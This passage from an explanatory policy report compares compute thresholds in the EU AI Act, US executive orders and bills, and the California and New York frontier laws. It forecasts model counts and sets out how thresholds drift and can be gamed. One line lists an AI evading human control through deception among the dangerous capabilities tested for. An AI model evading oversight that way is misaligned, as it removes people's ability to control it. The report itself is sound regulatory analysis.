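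The EU also has a second, lower number, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The AI Act defines these models by what they can do and doesn't name an amount of compute, so the Commission had to find a practical test. Its working paper in early 2025 proposed 10^22 operations (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025), and the final guidelines in July raised this to 10^23. A model above that level counts as general-purpose if it can also generate language, or produce images or video from text. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts examined eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which took 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train.

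The Commission links 10^23 to models with about a billion parameters. By the formula, a model of that size reaches 10^23 only after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is seven times larger but falls just below the threshold because it was trained on only 2 trillion tokens.

| Operations | Instrument | What the number identifies |
|---|---|---|
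| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines (2025) | General-purpose models, if they also generate text, images or video |
| 10^23 | US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | Models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act (2024) | General-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk |
| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | Models whose developers had to report to the government |
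| 10^26 | California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Covered models, with an added test of training cost |
| 10^26 | US AI Diffusion Framework (2025, since dropped) | "Controlled models" under export rules |
| 10^26 | Frontier AI laws in California and New York | Frontier models |
| 10^26 | South Korea's draft decree for its AI Basic Act (2025) | Systems with extra safety duties |

### How many models each number covers

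The lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, already covers hundreds of models. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* identified 81 models above it in 2024 and another 86 that might have passed it. By May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 that had probably passed it, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

For the higher thresholds, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast up to the end of 2028. They assumed that the total computing available for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year, a compromise between two sources that gave 3.4 and 6.3, using a weighting they call subjective. They then assigned 40 per cent of the computing to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

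Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90 per cent of training compute. The largest run's share matters a great deal because a larger share leaves less compute for other models. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying that share between roughly 5 and 50 per cent, along with other inputs.

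| | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, end of 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| Forecast, end of 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| Forecast, end of 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| Forecast, end of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI's list, to mid-2025 | 33, and 22 more possible | 2 with an estimate this high |

The forecasts are medians, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets, and all figures are running totals. Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their intervals. But they had fitted the method to data that included those years, so success was to be expected. Their medians may also be too low, because the database they used leaves out many less prominent models.

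Epoch's list provides a limited outside check on the forecast. It includes 33 models above 10^25, about halfway between the forecast medians of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, as expected for a count from mid-2025. It has estimates above 10^26 for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, compared with a forecast of seven by the end of 2025. The forecast may have been too high, or developers may have stopped publishing enough information for anyone to tell. In November 2026 the list still ended with models from about mid-2025, so it can't be used to check the forecast of 77 for the end of 2026.

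The count of 33 is uncertain. Epoch rates its estimate as high-precision for only nine models. For eight others, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives no figure but infers from each model's performance and its developer's resources that the compute was probably above 10^25.

Epoch made its own forecast for the higher threshold a month after Kumar and Manning made theirs. It expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to their 24. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios for 2027 gave about 10 and 80. It expected more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

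None of these figures equals the number of models a law covers. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU doesn't regulate models offered only in China, and might not apply the same duties to models that were on the market before August 2025. The forecasts could also undercount, because a company that modifies somebody else's model could come under the rules, and neither forecast includes modified versions. Epoch, for example, treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further.

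The largest training run that Epoch knew of in September 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is 50 times the EU's threshold and five times the American one. But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. Either that growth has slowed, or developers have since trained larger models without disclosing the compute.

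## Correcting and updating a compute threshold

As the technology changes, a fixed compute threshold starts to miss some dangerous models and cover some ordinary ones. Part of the reason, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* from the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A legal definition based on a proxy for a proxy can easily drift from its original purpose.

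### More capability from the same compute

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose efficiency triples every year. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. A developer who builds a model with that capability next year would stay under a threshold of 10^26, even though the model could do everything that worried the legislators. Early in the third year, the same capability would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 as well.

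The result depends heavily on the rate, which researchers don't know well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that puts the gain at 2 to 6 times a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10^26 | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
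|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 years and 4 months |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2 years and 1 month |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Algorithmic progress may not have a single yearly rate. One earlier estimate put the total gain in efficiency at 22,000 times over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest 3,360 times over the same period, or about 2.3 times a year. For tiny models trained with 10^16 operations, the gain may have been only 20 times over the decade. At 2023 levels of compute, replacing an older design with the transformer, on which today's language models are built, accounted for 72 per cent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. If progress comes in jumps like that, a statute that lowered its threshold by the same percentage every year would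 usually set it at the wrong level.

Erben and colleagues defend using a compute threshold only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. They don't claim that it can track a fixed level of ability, and they accept that older abilities will spread to models below it. This approach makes sense if the main danger lies in abilities nobody has seen before. It makes less sense if legislators are worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because the tenth model with that ability could do as much harm as the first.

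*The Closing Window* covers the second kind of danger and concludes that the threshold must fall as efficiency improves. Lowering it works only as long as regulators can detect the computers involved. No threshold would help if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

### Larger training budgets

Growth in spending, by contrast, is a reason to raise the threshold. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so the largest training run one year uses about a fifth of the compute of the largest run the next year. According to the Institute for Law and AI, the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer when the Biden administration chose a threshold of 10^26.

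xAI passed the threshold with Grok 3 in February 2025. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, points to the forecast of more than 200 such models by 2030 and argues that this was never the intention. She calls the resulting paperwork a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. The EU's lower number has aged faster. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months.

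Supporters of thresholds mostly agree that the number should change. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for national and international rules, describes 10^26 as a threshold meant to rise over time so that it affects only a few systems.

But a legislator can't correct for both efficiency and spending with the same number. Suppose a legislature set a threshold of 10^26 in 2024 and updated it in 2026. It would have to lower the threshold to 1.1 × 10^25 to keep covering the same abilities if efficiency tripled each year. It would have to raise the threshold to 2.5 × 10^27 to keep it in the same proportion to the largest training run if that run's compute grew fivefold each year. The second number is 225 times the first. An expert panel can't choose between them until the legislature decides whether it is regulating a fixed level of danger or the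 most advanced models at any given time.

### Ability copied from a larger model

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then uses another 2 × 10^24 to distil it into a smaller student trained from scratch. In the EU, the student's total includes the teacher's compute, so it is 2.02 × 10^26, well above the threshold. The Commission also treats smaller versions of a general-purpose model as general-purpose models, as Technology's Legal Edge explains.

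California's law instead counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model, according to the text in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Training a new student doesn't change the teacher, so the natural reading is that only the student's own 2 × 10^24 operations count, a fiftieth of the threshold. New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, originally also covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 removed that coverage and adopted California's wording.

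Supporters of California's approach can reply that the company has already had to assess the teacher. That helps when one company makes both models, but much less when a rival trains the student on answers collected through the teacher's API. The EU's rule is also hard to apply in that case, because the rival seldom knows how much compute went into the teacher.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies an existing model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The guidelines offer substitute figures for companies that can't find out the original amount. The final version of SB 1047 instead used fixed thresholds, covering fine-tuned versions of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3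 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The bank in the fifth test case, which fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records, would almost certainly fall below both limits. So would someone who used the same small amount of compute to remove the model's safeguards. Both limits measure how much work went into a change, which is a poor indicator of what the change did.

### Computing done after a question arrives

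A model can also perform better with no additional training compute if it does more work on each answer, for example by trying repeatedly. Suppose it solves a hard problem in 1 per cent of its attempts, and somebody can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 95 per cent after 300.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it uses extra compute when answering. The example comes from Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to stay under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or use more compute for inference. A regulator who counts cumulative compute can address some of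 the first three, but inference adds nothing to the count.

Adding inference compute to the threshold wouldn't be easy. Total inference depends largely on how popular a product is, so a homework helper with millions of users could exceed almost any threshold while a hacking tool with one user stayed far below it. Compute per answer would be a more sensible measure, but customers can often choose it themselves, so a developer couldn't declare one figure before release.

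Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that reinforcement learning has also become more important relative to pre-training. This is less of a problem, because the compute totals in California and the EU include reinforcement learning.

Erben and colleagues concede that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Heim and Koessler want regulators to update their thresholds and add other measures as the technology changes. Ansari is more critical but would also keep compute as a first screen.

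### Classifying the small biology model

The sixth test case is a hypothetical small model specialised in biology, with 10 billion parameters and trained on 5 trillion tokens of DNA. Training it takes 3 × 10^23 operations by the formula in the previous section.

Executive Order 14110 would have covered this model, because its threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequences was 10^23. The frontier laws passed since the order was revoked have not restored that lower threshold. California uses a single threshold of 10^26, more than 300 times the compute needed to train this model. According to Maldonado, New York, Illinois and a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives all use California's definition.

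More compute might not bring the model under California's law either. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law applies only to foundation models, which must be trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A developer could argue that a model trained only on DNA meets none of these conditions.

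In the EU, the model exceeds the Commission's compute threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models. But it probably falls outside the category because it produces DNA sequences, not language, images or video. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that narrow models, such as one that only transcribes speech, don't count as general-purpose even above the threshold. The developer would find it harder to argue for this exclusion if regulators agreed with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which counts models like this one as general-purpose.

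A lower threshold for biological models has gaps too. The drug-discovery system that generated 40,000 candidate poisons probably needed far fewer than 10^23 operations. A developer could also avoid the threshold by mixing in enough ordinary text that the training data was no longer "primarily" biological. In the EU this could backfire, because a model that generates text and was trained with more than 10^23 operations looks much more like a general-purpose model.

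Brundage and colleagues admit that their definition of frontier AI leaves out specialised models like this one. They suggest one threshold for general ability and others for particular areas of risk, and meeting any one of them would be enough. A threshold for biological risk could use the type of training data, a test result, or both.

### Alternatives to a fixed amount of compute

| Test | What somebody has to measure | When the developer learns it is covered | How a company could game it |
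|---|---|---|---|
| Compute relative to the largest training run | The developer's own compute and the largest rival's | Before training, if the line stays put | Hide a large run, or exaggerate one |
| General benchmark results | Scores on a broad set of tests, compared with the best models | After training | Withhold scores, or submit a weakened version |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Ability to help with weapons or hacking, or to escape human control | After training and specialist testing | Test half-heartedly, or not at all |
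| Designation by an agency | Whatever criteria the law lists | When the agency decides | Withhold information, lobby or sue |

**A relative compute threshold** would keep the number of covered models manageable, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) suggests. If a law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25. But if another company had secretly used 2.5 × 10^27, the threshold should be 2.5 × 10^26, and the law would be covering too many models. A regulator could collect the compute figures in confidence and publish a new threshold once a year, so that developers would at least know the threshold for the next twelve months.

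If a law ranked models and covered the top 20, a company could fill several places with variants of one model and push rivals off the list. A developer whose model ended up 21st also could not have known when it started training whether the model would be covered. This conflicts with the advice in Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, that developers should notify the regulator when they commit resources to pre-training. Under any relative rule, a dangerous model can also stop being covered just because someone else has trained a bigger one.

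**Benchmark results** are closer than compute to what legislators care about. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best performance on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Only the first definition includes systems, so it could cover a product that gets much of its ability from the tools around a model.

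Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show what it would take to measure a year's lag. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the research. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting this formula to 1,324 scores:

*score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))*

σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Because the difficulty of every benchmark is placed on a common scale, researchers can compare two models that never took the same test.

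GPT-5 scored 2.65 on this scale, and the best models had been improving by 0.55 a year, so a legal line one year behind GPT-5 would be at 2.10. That would cover o1-mini (2.16), the small model that would have escaped SB 1047, but not GPT-4.5 (2.09). However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for yearly progress is 0.45 to 0.67. The line would be at 2.20 and cover neither model if progress were 0.45 a year, or at 1.98 and cover both if it were 0.67. A court would have to use a margin smaller than the statistical error to decide whether a developer had broken the law.

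The line also depends on how fast the field progresses. Brundage and colleagues warn that a slowdown would leave very few systems covered. If progress fell to 0.1 a year, the line would be at 2.55. Only GPT-5 would be above it among the 17 models whose capabilities Ho and colleagues list.

The single scale also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A model built for hacking could have an unimpressive overall score. Ho and colleagues also had to leave out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, so models from a developer that published few results would not appear on the scale. A law based on the scale would have to require developers to submit to testing, and regulators would need a steady supply of new tests, because most benchmarks become too easy within months or years.

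The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test would have covered efficient models without anyone lowering the compute threshold. But its 2024 standard would have stayed fixed as the field improved, so it could eventually have covered very ordinary models. Legislators replaced it with the $100 million cost requirement before the governor vetoed the bill.

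**Tests for dangerous capabilities** can leave out highly capable models that pose little risk. Executive Order 14110 included such a test in a definition alongside its compute thresholds. The definition covered large, broadly trained models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block these uses.

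The Institute for Law and AI considers capability-based definitions more durable than compute thresholds but much harder to apply. Two laboratories can agree on how many operations a training run took and still disagree about whether a model gives a non-expert meaningful help with a weapon. Developers can also avoid bad results by not looking for them, so something other than test results has to trigger the duty to test. That trigger could be a compute threshold for large models and a rule about biological training data for small ones. Maldonado proposes that Congress ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a capability-based definition in consultation with industry and update it regularly.

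**Designation by an agency** lets officials respond to a model that a formula would miss. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. However, developers can't calculate in advance what the officials will decide.

American chemicals law uses a version of this approach that gives companies more warning. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, and anything not on it counts as new and needs a licence. The Institute for Law and AI suggests that "frontier" could likewise mean models whose abilities regulators don't yet understand. A model would leave the category once regulators had studied it. This suits the aim of watching for unknown dangers, but a well-understood model could still be dangerous and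 would need a separate rule.

### Who may change the number

A legislature can put the threshold in a statute or let an agency set it. A statutory threshold has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, but agencies have more expertise and can usually act faster.

American export controls on supercomputers show why thresholds need to be updated quickly. In the 1990s, the United States defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself stopped working, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to the Institute for Law and AI. The power to change the number doesn't help much when officials need a different measure.

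Even an agency can take several months to several years to change a threshold. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed change, invite comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and wait another 30 to 60 days. White House review of economically important rules can add several more months. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold that was right at the start of an 18-month process will be about five times too high at the end. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on chip sales to China. Congress can also shorten the process or set a deadline.

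Until 2024, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous term in a statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and courts now decide for themselves which reading is better. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of an energy law that covered "small electric motors". The Department of Energy decided that this meant motors of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. A court deferred to the department in 2011, but today it would have to interpret the term itself. A federal law that used "frontier model" without clearly letting an agency define it would invite the same dispute.

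Congress can prevent this by giving the power explicitly, but it has to decide how much to give. If it lets an agency change only the amount of compute, the agency can't switch to test results when compute stops being a useful measure. If it gives a very broad power, opponents can invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. For example, if an agency used a compute threshold for ten years and then added a capability test to catch a new kind of efficient model, a sceptical court might find that Congress had never clearly approved the expansion.

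The nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing over its legislative power, is a smaller obstacle for now. A statute only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws for violating the doctrine just twice, both times in 1935. Some commentators expect the court to become stricter.

### California's review and the Commission's power

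California's legislature kept the power to decide which developers are covered by SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust that coverage by regulation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments replaced that power with an annual report.

The Department of Technology must write this report by 1 January 2027 and every year after, recommending whether and how to update the law's definitions. It collected public comments until June 2026. As of August, the state's register entry, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filed report. The department's recommendations take effect only if the legislature passes a new law.

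The statute also requires the California Department of Technology to consider whether developers can apply a definition early and simply, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour compute over benchmark scores or dangerous-capability tests, so the department may well recommend a new compute threshold rather than a different measure. It also has to follow any federal definition as far as that is consistent with the law's purposes.

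The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, which amends non-essential parts of a law without the full legislative process. Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, says that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also supplement compute with benchmarks and other indicators. SB 1047 would have given a Californian agency a narrower power from 2027, to change the amounts of compute but not the cost requirement.

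The Act doesn't specify how the Commission should choose a new threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) identifies this gap and argues that a panel of experts would not fill it alone. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Erben and colleagues have proposed raising the threshold to 10^26 operations and reviewing it periodically. Based on Epoch's mid-2025 list, that would have cut the number of models known to exceed the threshold from 33 to 2. The higher threshold would also let the capabilities that needed 10^25 operations in 2023 spread further without triggering the presumption of systemic risk.

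The Commission has been slow to use its power. An internal note from early 2026 listed reviewing the compute threshold as a priority for the year but put off work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, experts and several EU governments had called for an update, and Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to one. Developers benefit from rules that don't change while they are training a model, and the Commission was about to start enforcing these rules in August. In September, Ansari still listed the threshold in force as 10^25.

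## Adding tests of company size in American laws and bills

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had no test of company size, only tests of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. A start-up with enough funding to train a model that met those tests would have had the same demanding duties as Google. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

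The cost test exempted developers without much money, and it would have exempted more models as computing got cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26. At half that price, it would buy 2.9 × 10^26, and the bill would not have covered new models trained with amounts of computing between those two figures.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill did not consider where people used a model or what decisions it helped them make.

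A year later he signed SB 53, which is hard to reconcile with that message. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, still applies regardless of where people use the model, and adds a test of the company's revenue. The small biology model from the earlier test cases falls outside SB 53, as it would have under SB 1047. The best defence of the change is that SB 53 imposes lighter duties. Developers mostly have to publish documents and report incidents, so covering a harmless model by mistake burdens its developer less, but lighter duties don't help with a dangerous model that the law fails to cover.

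### SB 53, one test at a time

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A company can work out its position by answering four questions in order.

1. Is the model a foundation model, which means a general-purpose one trained on broad data?
2. Did training take more than 10^26 operations in total?
3. Did the company train the model itself? Starting a training run that is meant to pass the threshold is enough, but renting somebody else's model is not.
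4. Did the company and its affiliates together have gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year?

Three yeses make the company a frontier developer, and a fourth makes it a large frontier developer.

| Under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
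| Refrain from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | No | Yes |
| Tell the state about risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Pay up to $1 million for each violation of the publication and reporting rules | No | Yes |

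The lower tier is rather weak, as the last row shows. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report a critical incident, but the law's civil penalty for failing to do so applies only to large developers.

OpenAI hasn't said how much compute it used to train GPT-6 Astra. If the total passed 10^26 operations, OpenAI must meet the full set of SB 53 duties for the model, whether people use it through ChatGPT, a business subscription or the API. The firms that sell the invoice sorter and the applicant-ranking tool have no duties under SB 53, because neither trained a frontier model.

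The revenue test counts money from any source. A supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales would become a large frontier developer as soon as it started training a model of this size, even if it had never sold an AI product. A small laboratory owned by the chain would also count as large, because the test adds the owner's revenue to the laboratory's. Without this rule, a rich company could avoid the test by putting its AI work in a subsidiary that earned nothing.

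### What New York dropped

New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. An early version, S. 6953-A, covered models that met two tests, 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, and any model distilled from one of them. Its duties applied to "large developers", defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, with at least one model costing more than $5 million. Universities doing academic research were exempt.

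In its March 2026 amendments, New York's legislature removed the cost test and the clause on distilled models, and replaced the spending test for large developers with California's test of $500 million in revenue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Dropping distilled models mainly affected companies already above the $100 million spending threshold, which would otherwise have needed a safety protocol for their distilled models as well as for the originals. Suppose a small company spent $6 million distilling a rival's frontier model and had trained no other frontier models. The early version would have called the result a frontier model, but the company would have had no duties, because its total spending was far below the $100 million needed to make it a large developer.

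The switch from spending to revenue had a bigger effect on companies that spend heavily before they earn much. A laboratory that had spent $300 million on computing for frontier models and earned nothing would have had every duty under the early version, but has only the lighter ones under the amended law. Removing the cost test, by contrast, broadened the law's scope, since a developer can no longer avoid the law by training a model of 10^26 operations cheaply.

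Illinois's legislature passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the federal proposals of June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill uses California's definition of a frontier model, as Maldonado noted, so it adds no new compute threshold. A developer can calculate training compute once for all three states.

### Spending and revenue in the FRONTIER Act

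Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI models. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) explained that the draft's heavier duties would apply to companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. He expected these duties to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

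Seven weeks later the sponsors moved the frontier rules into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, and changed the test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, based on what a company and its affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Test | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
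| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a risk plan; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report on internal use every three months |
| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire a licensed organisation to judge continuously whether the plan is good enough |

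Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. A company has to meet both the revenue test and the AI spending test, so one with $6 billion in revenue and $9 billion of AI spending stays in the middle tier.

The top two tiers differ in what an outsider checks. A large developer's auditor checks whether the company followed its own plan. A very large developer also needs a verification organisation, which checks whether the plan and the company's safeguards are adequate. To meet the standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organisation must report at least every six months, and its work also covers models the company uses only internally.

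The lowest tier has more force than California's because any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. But reports on new models have to include only those catastrophic risk assessments carried out under the developer's risk plan. Developers in this tier don't need a plan, so their reports may contain little about danger.

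The bill's tiers depend on computing, revenue and spending, and a company that only uses someone else's model isn't a frontier developer at all. The text therefore doesn't support the claims in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) that obligations would depend on what a system can do and that companies which only use other firms' AI tools would carry the lightest requirements. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) calls the framework "risk-based", which is true only if money and computing are good guides to risk.

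H.R. 9925 counts whatever a company pays to develop, train, fine-tune, modify, secure or evaluate AI as AI spending. Its definition does not mention the cost of running a finished model for customers, which can be very large for a popular chatbot. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would count only spending on broadly capable models, but H.R. 9925 has no such limit. A carmaker that had trained one frontier model could therefore pass $1 billion mainly through its work on self-driving cars.

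The measurement period matters for companies that grow quickly. Suppose a company has no revenue until January 2027 and then earns $100 million a month. SB 53 compares the previous calendar year's revenue with its threshold, so the company stays in the lighter tier throughout 2027, even though it earns $1.2 billion that year. H.R. 9925 would test the company on the first day of every month. If the company had already spent $1 billion on AI, it would become a large developer on 1 February 2027 and would normally have 90 days to publish its plan.

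The printed bill also has drafting mistakes, including a multiplication sign where the exponent should be, so the threshold reads as 10 times 26, or 260 operations. Taken literally, that threshold would cover every foundation model ever trained. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the intended figure, 10^26.

H.R. 9925 has a less obvious mistake that affects its money tests. California counts companies that control each other directly or indirectly, but H.R. 9925 defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". A subsidiary that its parent owns directly might therefore not count as an affiliate, and the company could argue that its parent's money doesn't belong in the total. The sponsors almost certainly didn't intend this, and they could fix it with a few words.

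### Thresholds that can only rise

H.R. 9925 would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the numbers by regulation but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and give developers at least 180 days' notice of a change.

The bill also says that the thresholds the Under Secretary chooses should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't, taking into account inflation, training costs and advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. But if the Under Secretary found that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could help somebody build a weapon, the criteria would support a lower threshold and only Congress could set one, by passing another law.

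Raising the thresholds is easier to defend if the aim is to cover only the leading companies, because inflation and growing budgets would otherwise push ordinary developers over a fixed dollar threshold. Letting officials raise the thresholds but not lower them also reassures small developers that the heavy duties won't suddenly be extended to them.

### Two developers, ranked in opposite order

Suppose a laboratory and a conglomerate have each trained one foundation model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler estimate would cost about $140 million in computing. Over the past 36 months, the laboratory has earned $80 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI. The conglomerate has earned $20 billion, mostly from other businesses, and spent $600 million on AI. Both earned their money at a steady rate, about $27 million a year for the laboratory and about $6.7 billion for the conglomerate.

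| Law or bill | Laboratory | Conglomerate |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered | Covered, with the same duties |
| Early version of RAISE | Large developer | Large developer |
| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | Lighter tier | Large frontier developer |
| H.R. 9925 | Large frontier developer | Lightest tier |

Under SB 53, only the conglomerate has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, because only its revenue is above $500 million a year. Under H.R. 9925, the laboratory meets both tests for the middle tier, with more than $50 million in revenue and more than $1 billion of AI spending. The conglomerate has four times the revenue needed for the top tier, but it has spent too little on AI to qualify even for the middle one. Only the laboratory would therefore need a plan, a yearly audit and a place on the federal register.

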